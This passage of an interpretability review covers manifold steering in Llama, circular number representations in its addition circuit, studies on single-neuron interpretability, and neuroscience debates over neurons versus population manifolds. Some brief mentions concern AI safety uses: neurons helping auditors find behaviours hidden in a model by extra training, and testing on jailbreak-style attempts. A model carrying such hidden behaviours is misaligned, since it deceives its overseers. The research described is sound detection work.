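| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The straight line was, on average, 2.8 times as unnatural as the curve. The search that started from outputs also led back towards the curve, but the match was much less close when the concept was age.

The effects are large, but part of the curve's advantage over a straight line comes from how the curve was made. It passes through or near the average state for every answer, so a route from Monday to Thursday visits the model's own states for Tuesday and Wednesday, and we would expect the model to give those answers along the way. A zigzag of short straight lines from each day to the next would visit the same states, so beating one long straight line doesn't show that the model needs a smooth curve between the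 days. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the same work, describes both the activity and the outputs as seven clusters arranged in a circle, which also fits Gupta's view that the weekdays are separate states.

The jumps along the straight line are also compatible with linear features. If each day had its own direction, a state halfway between Monday and Thursday would contain half of each feature, and the model's output would be split between those two days, with no reason to pass through Tuesday. The result counts against a single "day" direction that runs from Monday to Sunday, but few people would expect one.

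A second experiment is harder to explain by patterns learned from training text. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the 25 points of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long sequence of words from a random walk between neighbouring points. As the model read the sequence, its activity came to form a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted column but barely affected the row, and moving along the other did the opposite. Steering in a straight line again produced jumps. Word statistics from training could not have supplied this grid, so the geometry must reflect something the model computed from the prompt.

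In all of these tasks, the answers are positions on the curve, and the researchers knew the order of the answers beforehand. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether concepts such as refusal or flattery have a comparable geometry. They also note that they changed what the model was about to output, not an intermediate step in its reasoning.

### The car that jumps

Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next image in mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The network placed the car's positions on a strongly curved path in a 64-dimensional space, even though position is a single number and might seem ideal for a linear feature. The path nearly returns to its starting point because the network gives similar states to the wall at one end and the goal at the other.

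Straight-line distance between two states had almost no correlation (0.06) with the distance between positions along the path of outputs, while distance along the curve had a correlation of 0.99. When the researchers moved the state along the curve from a position of −0.4 to 0.4, the predicted images showed the car driving smoothly up the hill. When they moved it in a straight line, the car blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end. Goodfire explains that some straight routes cross large empty regions where the output is garbled, while others pass through the state for a different position, so the car appears there.

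The images are good evidence that a straight route can fail even for a quantity as simple as position. The correlation of 0.99 is not good evidence of this, because both sides of the comparison come from the same distances between states and would agree closely in almost any network. The network has no output for the car's position, so Wurgaft and colleagues calculated a probability for each position from how close the activity was to the average state for that position. In the interactive version of the example, each image is a blend of the 20 nearest real states, according to Goodfire's caption, so a blurred car marks a state far from real ones and is not the network's own prediction.

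### An addition mechanism that works on circles

None of these steering experiments shows how a network computes with a curve. Feucht and colleagues come closest with their work on how Llama 3.1 8B gets from August to February by way of the number 14.

The model represents a number n by its position on several circles. On a circle with period T, the angle is 2πn/T, so the position gives the remainder when n is divided by T. For 14, the remainders are 0, 4 and 4 on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The number 4 has the same three remainders, but a circle with period 20 puts 4 and 14 on opposite sides. The model also has circles with periods 50 and 100.

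Addition then becomes a set of small problems, one for each circle. For 18 + 4, the circle with period 10 needs only 8 + 4 = 12, which leaves 2, and the circle with period 5 needs 3 + 4 = 7, which also leaves 2. On any circle, adding numbers means adding angles, and the cosine of a sum of angles is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The right-hand side needs products, which a weighted sum can't compute. The neurons in Llama's MLP blocks can compute them because each one multiplies two separate readings of its input. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that perform most of this computation. For the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of them take one reading mainly from the starting month, day or hour and the other mainly from the number to add.

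The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Each neuron's output vector is like an arrow in the plane of its group's circle. The neuron's activation sets the arrow's length, and the arrows add up to one that points at the answer. This sum is very similar to the population vector that Georgopoulos and colleagues calculated for reaching, except that the network itself adds the arrows.

Feucht and colleagues tested the mechanism by swapping activity between questions. Their method searches for a subspace in which replacing the activity from one prompt with that from another changes the answer as predicted. When they put the activity for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For months, these answers were about as accurate as the model's normal answers, and for weekdays and hours at least 40 per cent were as predicted. The opposite swap, from months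 into plain sums, made the model output the predicted number in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100. It never made the model output a month. The swaps also kept 9 and 21 distinct, although both lead to September. For some questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the activity still contained the correct sum, 30, but the model converted it to the wrong month.

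Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, so the circles and the individual neurons are parts of one explanation.

The direct test of the circles is weaker. Feucht and colleagues set the angles on all the relevant circles to those of a different number, and the model's answers changed to match, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. They take this to mean that the circles alone may not override the rest of the computation. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". Feucht and colleagues also studied only addition in one model, and how that model turns 14 into February remains unexplained.

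### Limits, breakdowns and mechanisms

People cite all of these experiments as causal evidence for manifolds, but the experiments support different conclusions. The monkey experiments found a limit on which states a circuit can learn to generate in a few hours, and in what order. That limit would exist even if no other part of the brain read position on the manifold, because the experimenters' computer read it.

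Steering a language model along a straight line is almost the reverse case. The researcher sets the state directly, so the experiment tests what later layers do with it, not whether the circuit can reach it. When those layers produce nonsense, the most likely reason is that such states didn't occur in training. Most trained networks behave oddly on inputs unlike their training data, whatever their units are. The breakdown shows where the natural states lie and that later layers depend on them, but not which features of those states the layers use.

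An account of a mechanism has to identify the inputs, the parts that combine them and the result, and predict the effect of changing each one. The addition study does most of this for the number circles, and also shows why successful steering can mislead. Wurgaft and colleagues could steer Llama smoothly along the ring of weekdays at layer 28. But at layer 18, where the same model computes the sum, the answer has no such ring. A researcher who knew only the steering result might have concluded that the model counts forward around the week.

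In animals, the hypothalamus experiments come closest to showing a mechanism, because they connect the persistence of activity along the line to the coupling between cells. A link from activity along the line to behaviour is still missing.

The closest animal counterpart to moving activity straight through the middle of a ring would be to force a head-direction population into a state between two opposite directions and watch where the activity went. If connections maintain the ring, the activity should return to it. An ordinary pass through a transformer doesn't pull activity back this way, since each layer processes the altered state once and passes on the result. Off-manifold failure in Llama is therefore a different phenomenon from return to the line in a mouse, even though both involve leaving a manifold.

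### Do the individual cells do all the work?

Experimenters cannot manipulate a manifold directly. Vinograd and colleagues stimulated five cells at a time, and the cursor in Sadtler's experiment responded to the spikes of individual units. One might therefore object that only the cells had causal effects and that the manifold is just a summary of their activity.

The usual reply is that only some combinations of cells have the effect. Stimulating five cells that contribute to the slow dimension moved activity along the line, while stimulating other cells pushed it off the line or did neither. In Sadtler's experiment, monkeys could learn to produce one set of activity combinations but not another with the same units.

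This reply is not enough by itself, because the right combinations may follow from facts about single cells. If a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' rates, for instance, equal and opposite changes in the two rates have no effect on it, but we could predict this by adding the two neurons' effects. The cells of the slow dimension in the hypothalamus may also be special because they excite one another, which is a fact about the connections between individual cells. In the barrel cortex, trained mice could detect arbitrary groups of cells, so the particular combination does not always matter.

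The population description adds more when the effect of a push depends on the state of the rest of the population. After the same sideways push, activity in the hypothalamus returned to different places, depending on where along the line it had been. To predict where it ended up, one would need to know more than what each stimulated cell does on its own. One would also need the current activity of the whole group and the connections within it, and position on the line summarizes the relevant part. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes the line a cause in its own right, but an experimenter who ignored it would predict the wrong outcome.

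The objection takes a different form in language models. When researchers steer the residual stream, they change a vector whose axes have no special role, so they are not acting through neurons in that layer. The change still affects the output partly through neurons in later MLP blocks. In the addition study, it can be traced from the circles through particular neurons and back to circles. Two of the 28 neurons track only whether the sum is odd or even, and when Feucht and colleagues set just those two to zero, probability moved from the right answer to its immediate neighbours. Both the circle with period 2 and a description of what the two neurons do predict that error.

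## Evidence for the individual neuron as a unit

Two of the 28 neurons in Llama's addition circuit track whether a sum is odd or even. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that short descriptions also fit most other neurons in language models.

Three years earlier, the evidence counted against the individual neuron as a unit. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two discouraging results from 2023. Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

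### Neurons with two poles

Many current language models use neurons that multiply two readings of the residual stream x:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The terms g and u are lists of weights. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. The MLP block then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a vector fixed by training.

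If the gate reading g · x is 4, SiLU turns it into 3.93. The activation is then about 11.8 when u · x = 3 and about −11.8 when u · x = −3, so the neuron adds a large multiple of w in the first case and subtracts the same amount in the second. If the gate reading is −4, the activation has a magnitude of only about 0.2 for either value of u · x, so the neuron adds or subtracts very little of w.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". This makes sense because they push the output in opposite directions. But it also makes the count more favourable, because a neuron that responds positively to one thing and negatively to something unrelated has two clean poles.

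### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Cammarata co-wrote the paper that made it known and now thinks that he and his co-authors misread it. 高 (2026) describes his new reading in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on his essay. In this reading, the neuron detects V shapes, so it also responds to a fox's pointed face, flames and the jets of a fireboat, while round shapes push its activation negative. The older method generated an image that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in those images and misled the researchers.

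Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first illustrated superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now finds that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons respond to anything that faces the camera and looks symmetrical, including the front of a car.

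These readings are plausible, but with enough ingenuity one can find something in common between almost any two pictures. A better test is whether "V shape" predicts the neuron's responses to images that nobody used to come up with that description. The neuron's negative response to round things is some evidence that it does, since the same description covers both the positive and negative responses.

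The retrained versions of InceptionV1 are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If the same number of neurons can be easy to interpret, a shortage of neurons can't have made the original ones hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron covers many kinds of car in the small versions, while the large versions have separate neurons for particular kinds.

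高 describes a harsher test in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, combining the roles of what had been ten detectors for curves at different angles. This result counts against the expectation that a crowded network will mix unrelated features. But superposition works best for features that are rarely active together, and curves are common in photographs, so even its defenders might expect little superposition in an early vision layer.

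*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, finds that in AlexNet, another early image classifier, neurons explain the network's activity less completely than principal components do and are harder for people to understand. AlexNet lacks the improvements to which Cammarata attributes the cleaner neurons, so both findings could be right, in which case how far a neuron serves as a unit depends on the architecture.

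### How many jobs a neuron has

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new responses related to the ones it already has. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition predicts that the things a neuron detects are an arbitrary collection, whereas on Cammarata's account each is related to one of the others, though the ends of the chain may have nothing in common. The two kinds of neuron could look much the same in a finished network, so the best evidence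 comes from watching neurons develop during training, as Cammarata did.

Whether such a chain counts as one job or three depends partly on definition, and Cammarata acknowledges that this affects his percentages. They also depend on whether weaker activations are included. One neuron activates most strongly for the *Titanic*, but more weakly for other voyages and steam engines, among other things. Some jobs looked unrelated because of errors in the audit. For example, the *Titanic* neuron also detects that the word "boat" is about to appear, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, considering only strong activations, about 97 per cent of poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

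Older counts were biased in the other direction. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, consider a neuron that is active for both "lender" and "riverside". Standard measures count these as two unrelated concepts, but both are senses of the word "bank", and the neuron may be responding to that word.

Researchers can avoid these disputes by training networks on data whose categories they already know. *Revenge of Monosemanticity (2026)* uses clustered data and networks of 4,096 hidden neurons. It counts a neuron as specialized if its weights match one cluster closely enough, then checks whether its activity comes mainly from inputs in that cluster. A substantial fraction of the specialized neurons pass this test. In two of the experiments, the specialized neurons alone, with new output weights, recovered most of the full network's performance. These results show that ordinary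 training can produce single-purpose neurons, although clustered data is much tidier than language.

The essay also drew sharp criticism, some of it collected in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand (2026)*, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the big picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's do not directly contradict each other, because one can label most of a machine's parts without being able to explain what the machine does.

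### Removing the weak activations

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the claims more formally in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons of each MLP block into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at any one moment. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations to zero on each pass through the model, its loss, the standard measure of error in predicting text, rose by 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the probability that the model gives to the correct next token would fall by about 6 per cent on average.

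The result depends on the axes along which the activity is measured. After a random rotation, a layer's activations would roughly follow a bell curve. The strongest 7.8 per cent would then account for only about 38 per cent of the sum of squared activations, so discarding the rest would probably do far more damage. Activity can be concentrated in a few neurons only if the neurons' axes differ from arbitrary ones.

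Sparse neurons could still be unintelligible, so the second test was of their roles. For each strong activation, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones it affected, then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method improves on reading the texts that activate a neuron and judging whether they are alike, because it measures whether the activations play similar roles in the network. The number of modes still depends on how finely one groups the activations.

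For the third test, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model then used the description in three ways:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell whether a neuron will fire in a passage, against random text | 95% correct |
| Simulate its activations token by token, where they are strong | Recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write text to activate it | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

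The 95 per cent figure is the least impressive of these results, because a passage about Colorado is easy to distinguish from random text. Distinguishing it from a passage about Utah would be harder. The simulation is a much harder test, because the simulated values have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. The written texts show that a description can apply beyond the examples it was based on. Hubel and Wiesel searched for the stimulus that drove a cell best, while here a model could write one from a description of a sentence or two.

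Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Their case that the others each represent one thing concerns activations above roughly the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. These activations account for most of a neuron's influence and most of what a short description can predict.

Their finding about sparsity has independent support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. If neurons are as sparse as SAE features in general, SAEs lose one of their main advantages, and neurons have the further benefit of being part of the original network.

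### Judging a neuron by what it writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the model's output, whereas most earlier researchers had looked at what makes them fire. A neuron can fire in many contexts, but it always adds a multiple of the same vector w, so its effect may be simpler than the range of contexts that activate it.

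One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows the difference between what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. It is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the answers are "John the Ripper" and "John", and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

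Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number later in the network changes when a number at an earlier point changes slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages these tables over many token positions, which gives one fixed translation from a layer's activity into words. They also found that some positions give very noisy results that corrupt the average.

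With this tool, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure measures something different from Cammarata's 90 per cent, so it is not a stricter version of it. For example, the "John" neuron would probably pass this test, but an audit based on its triggers might assign it two unrelated jobs. The lens also translates everything into words, but some neurons in the addition circuit add an arrow in the plane of a number circle, and it is unclear what word would stand for that.

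Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. When they studied how models recall facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that recall usually depends on a population of neurons, even though their individual contributions can generally be interpreted.

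Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen for what activates them and what they write generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model through extra training. These are good results for units that need no training of their own.

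### Larger models need more neurons at once

The 92.2 per cent figure came from a single model, so it does not show how sparsity changes with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent, rather than fixing the number of neurons, and found how many neurons each model had to keep.

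In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold across the same family, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
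|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers are compatible with every neuron having one clear function. But that alone would not make a model easy to understand, because a full account of one prediction by the largest Gemma model might involve 286,000 neurons. Explaining only what makes one answer differ from another is more manageable, and involved 100 neurons in the case of verb agreement.

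Tigges and colleagues left a shared expert that processes every token untouched. When inneratom-ai counted it, the same rule kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of the original 7.8 per cent. When it ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent of them to stay within the limit. This is still sparse, but less so than the original figure suggests.

Part of the selectivity of expert neurons may come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens. If the router sends an expert similar tokens, its neurons have little opportunity to respond to unrelated ones. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

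The choice of text may matter even more than the choice of model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that descriptions are most valuable where a model does something unfamiliar, so researchers should test them on such material. Its suggestions include gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Patterns learned from the prompt are a particularly good test because they resemble the grid of arbitrary words that Llama arranged into a curved sheet. No description written from ordinary text could mention that grid, so researchers would need to find out whether the old descriptions still predict what the neurons do there, or whether only the sheet explains their activity.

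### Whether Goodfire contradicts itself

Goodfire published these neuron essays and much of the work on rhyme curves, number circles and steering along manifolds. Tigges and colleagues find that single neurons have identifiable roles. They treat manifolds as an alternative to neurons, writing that if single neurons rarely had such roles, the meaningful units might be groups of neurons, or directions and manifolds in activation space.

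That finding removes one reason for turning to manifolds, but it isn't evidence against them. A population of neurons with clear tuning to a shared variable forms a manifold, so we would expect to find clean neurons where neurons tile a curve, much as SAE features tile the character count. For example, one neuron might respond to lines of about 40 characters and another to lines of about 55. The description of each neuron could pass every test, but a researcher would still have to notice that both neurons track the same count. Cammarata considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

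The two lines of work also mostly study different parts of the network. Researchers have found most of the curved features in the residual stream, while the neuron papers concern MLP blocks. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the residual stream has to compress much more. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, has about 459,000 MLP neurons across its layers, all writing to a stream of only 4,096 dimensions. Their output vectors can't all be at right angles, even if every neuron has a single purpose.

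The claims could conflict over weak activations. The neuron papers find that these matter little, but they can add precision when units represent positions on a curve. In the example of twelve units spaced around a circle, two neighbouring units together give the angle to within about two degrees. Keeping only the stronger one moves the estimate to the nearest multiple of 30 degrees, which can be wrong by up to 15. A small average rise in loss could hide such errors, since few tokens in ordinary text depend on an exact count or angle. Removing the weak activations while a model breaks lines at a fixed width, or adds two numbers, would show whether its neurons are separate detectors or points on a scale.

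### What privileged axes add to geometry

Since distances between states survive rotation, a purely geometric description leaves something out if the axes of single neurons are privileged.

The distances between a layer's inputs do not determine what an MLP computes from them. Suppose that two neurons receive the values (1, −1) and that each turns negative values into zero. The output is (1, 0). Rotating the input by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the neurons leave unchanged because neither value is negative, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation preserves the distances between inputs but changes the output, so the computation depends on the axes defined by the individual neurons.

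Having a privileged axis does not by itself make a neuron meaningful to a person. The neurons studied in 2023 had equally privileged axes, and researchers could make little sense of them. The case for neurons as units therefore needs both a mechanism that acts on each neuron separately and evidence that each neuron has a stable role. The 2026 studies supply much of that evidence for language models.

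*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla et al., 2024) tests whether different individuals' brains arrive at the same axes. It measures how well individual response profiles in one system match those in another, and checks whether the match gets worse when one of the systems is rotated.

Suppose that in each of two brains one unit responds to faces and another to places, and that the two signals are independent and have equal variance. Each unit then has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart in the other brain. If the second brain's responses are rotated by 45 degrees, each of its units mixes faces and places, and the best correlation between units in the two brains falls to 0.71. The rotation leaves the distances between states unchanged, so comparing the geometry of the responses would not reveal it. If the original axes had been arbitrary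 in each brain, the rotation would, on average, not have changed the correlations between units either.

Khosla and colleagues found that brains consistently favour certain axes, in both vision and hearing. Artificial networks trained on natural images or sounds also favoured certain axes, which partly aligned with those of the brain. Measures that take the axes into account distinguished better between rival models of the sensory systems. Khosla and colleagues also showed that favouring certain axes can improve generalization and reduce the wiring that later stages need. For example, a later stage that uses only information about faces can connect to a few units if faces have their own axis, but needs many connections if every unit mixes faces with other things.

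This is good evidence that the brain's axes aren't arbitrary, but it may not apply to individual neurons. The human data came from functional MRI, in which each measurement is an average over a very large number of neurons. The favoured axes could therefore belong to patches of cortex with similar cells, and the neurons within a patch might still differ in ways that don't recur from person to person.

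### Cell types that shape a manifold

Biological neurons also come in different types, which gives the brain a second way to make some axes special. According to The Transmitter's *Population coding*, Liset de la Prida's analysis of different kinds of sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of synchronised activity in the hippocampus, led to the discovery that specific types of neurons control the properties of neural manifolds.

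*Cell-type-specific manifold analysis discloses independent geometric transformations in the hippocampal spatial code* recorded two types of excitatory cell in area CA1, one deeper in the layer than the other, as mice ran along a track. Activity in each type formed a ring that represented the animal's place on the track, but the two rings could change in different ways when the surroundings changed. An analysis that pooled all the cells would have shown a single manifold changing shape, but not that it had two components that behaved separately.

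Cell types can matter without every neuron having its own special axis. Deep cells could exchange roles, or their shared activity could be rotated among them, without changing the shape of the deep ring. A rotation that mixed deep and superficial cells would preserve all distances in the combined population but erase the boundary between the two rings. The privileged unit here is larger than a neuron but smaller than the whole population, and an experimenter can find it only by knowing which cell produced which signal.

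## Arguments about which level of description is real

Both sides of the neuroscience debate accept that brains contain neurons and that populations of neurons have joint states. They disagree over which should come first in an explanation of behaviour, and whether the other then has any further causal role. They have argued mostly from examples, but the examples rest on assumptions about explanation and causation that philosophers have examined separately. Interpretability researchers make the same assumptions when they call a feature real.

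### Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian explanations

The Sherringtonian view takes its name from Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing which neuron connects to which. Its supporters expect to explain thinking in the same way, by attributing each step to particular cells and the connections between them. Their standard example is a monkey judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. Cells in MT, a visual area, respond to motion in particular directions and pass signals to cells in the parietal cortex, which add up the evidence over time. The monkey moves its eyes when the total for one direction reaches a threshold.

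The rival view takes its name from John Hopfield, who showed in 1982 how a network could store memories as stable states of the whole network. Hopfieldians explain thinking by movement through a state space, or by the transformation of one space into another. They point out that the combined activity of the parietal cells adds up evidence, although many of the cells do not do so individually. On this view, the population's path through the space explains the decision, and the neurons and their connections explain the path, much as a ball's speed explains why a window broke and the throw explains the speed. Sherringtonians accept that populations carry codes, but they explain thinking primarily by the cells and their connections.

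Hopfieldians cite a memory task in which monkeys saw two pictures and later had to recognise them or pick them out. Activity in the prefrontal cortex had fewer dimensions on trials where the monkey made a mistake, and the difference disappeared when the analysis left out nonlinear mixed selectivity. Only a population of cells has a dimensionality, so Hopfieldians say that their opponents cannot use it to explain the mistakes. But a Sherringtonian can calculate dimensionality from the cells' responses, just as one can calculate a manifold from tuning curves. The result is also a correlation, and a lapse of attention might both reduce the dimensionality and cause the mistake.

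A more general argument against the Sherringtonian view concerns thoughts with parts, such as the thought that snow is white. If one neuron carried the whole thought, the brain would need a separate neuron for every thought it could have. If separate neurons stood for snow, white and the link between them, no neuron would carry the whole thought. This argument assumes that only single neurons can carry content on the Sherringtonian view. But Sherringtonians already accept population codes, so they can say that the three connected neurons carry the thought together.

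Hopfieldians also claim greater generality, because the activity of any network of neurons traces a path through a state space, while some systems may have no useful description in terms of particular cells. However, any set of signals has a state space, including the prices of a hundred unrelated shares. Researchers need to explain why neural activity stays in a small part of its space, and the connections between cells are a leading explanation.

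The Hopfieldians' most persuasive point is that the path of a population's activity looks much the same whichever of its neurons an experimenter records, which would mean that the identity of any one neuron doesn't matter much. This holds when the recorded neurons are a fair sample of one kind of cell, but not in the hippocampus, where deep and superficial cells form rings that can change separately. Hopfieldians also expect Sherringtonian explanations to work in the spinal cord and the sense organs, so part of the dispute is about where each kind of explanation applies.

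### Manifolds as real as chairs

Juan Gallego, who studies motor control at the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon, argues in a podcast interview (Brain Inspired, *BI 234 Juan Gallego*, 2026) that manifolds are as real as chairs and tables, and that they influence what an animal does.

Gallego argues that manifolds are real because they stay the same when other things change. A trained monkey's manifold for a task looks the same two years later, although the electrodes are by then recording different neurons. Comparing manifolds usually requires a mathematical transformation to line them up, which could itself create the match. In a control Gallego describes, two monkeys doing the same task had more similar manifolds than one monkey doing two closely related tasks on the same day, even though the single monkey's recordings came from the same neurons. This shows that the transformation cannot make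 just any two manifolds match. The result also fits the rival explanation that the task shapes the manifold, so the ring-shaped manifold that persists during sleep is better evidence of a constraint inside the brain.

His main example of causal power comes from Joe Paton's laboratory. Rats heard two tones and reported whether the gap between them was longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds. Activity in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, followed the same path on each trial, at a speed related to the passage of time. When the experimenters cooled the striatum, the activity slowed and the rats judged that less time had passed. Suppose the gap is 1.6 seconds and cooling slows the activity by 10 per cent. At the second tone, the activity has reached the point it would normally reach after 1.44 seconds, so the rat answers "shorter".

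The path correctly predicts which way the judgement shifts. But cooling affects every cell in the region, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the population's speed from the effect of slower activity in individual cells. When the interviewer raises a similar worry, Gallego replies that manifolds can be reduced to neurons, but that nobody could predict the path without analysing the neurons together. His reply concerns what researchers can predict and doesn't settle whether the path or the individual neurons cause behaviour.

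"The manifold caused the movement" is also ambiguous. *A neural manifold view of the brain* (Perich and Narain, 2025) defines manifolds as mathematical descriptions of a biological entity, namely the collective states that a population can be in, given the constraints on it. A range of possible states does not cause anything, but the population's actual state can, and so can the connections and shared inputs that keep it out of other states. The monkeys' failure to learn some cursor rules is evidence about those constraints, while the cooling experiment is evidence about the actual state and how fast it changes.

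Matthew Perich takes a milder position in his essay for The Transmitter, calling the choice between neurons and manifolds a false dichotomy. He compares neurons to the words of an article, which nobody would summarise by defining each word in turn. The comparison is partly apt, because a paraphrase can keep an article's meaning while changing most of its words. But deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Similarly, a few units can matter a great deal even if meaning is found at the population level, and Perich accepts that small numbers of specific neurons can be essential for recalling a memory.

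### What a circuit adds

In *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) argue that a manifold only describes a computation, and that explaining the computation requires knowing the circuit that produces the manifold.

Their best example is the fruit fly's sense of direction. The cells that track the fly's heading form a physical ring, and a bump of activity moves round it as the fly turns. More than 20 years earlier, theorists had proposed a circuit for this in which neighbouring cells excite one another and widespread inhibition prevents a second bump. Two other groups of cells, with connections shifted to one side or the other, push the bump round when the animal turns. Researchers later traced the fly's wiring with electron microscopes and found the predicted connections.

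Researchers could not have identified that circuit from the ring of states. Models produce the same ring through excitation between neighbours or through structured inhibition, and rodent head-direction cells seem to lack strong connections with one another. But a manifold without a mechanism can still generate testable predictions, contrary to what Langdon and colleagues write. Sadtler's group used a manifold alone to predict which cursor rules monkeys would learn, though they lacked an explanation of why the monkeys' learning was limited in this way.

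Langdon and colleagues also describe a simple kind of wiring that shows how a circuit can make a population quantity matter. Let r be the list of firing rates and J the table of connection strengths, and suppose that the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is mᵢ × nⱼ, where m and n are two fixed lists of numbers. The input that the population sends back to itself is then

J r = m (n · r)

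With three neurons and weights n = (1, 0, 1), the rates r = (1, 2, 3) and r = (4, 7, 0) both give n · r = 4. The population sends itself the same input in both cases, although every neuron's rate is different, because individual rates affect this input only through the weighted sum. That sum is a Hopfieldian variable, and it determines the input because of the pattern of connections, which is a Sherringtonian fact.

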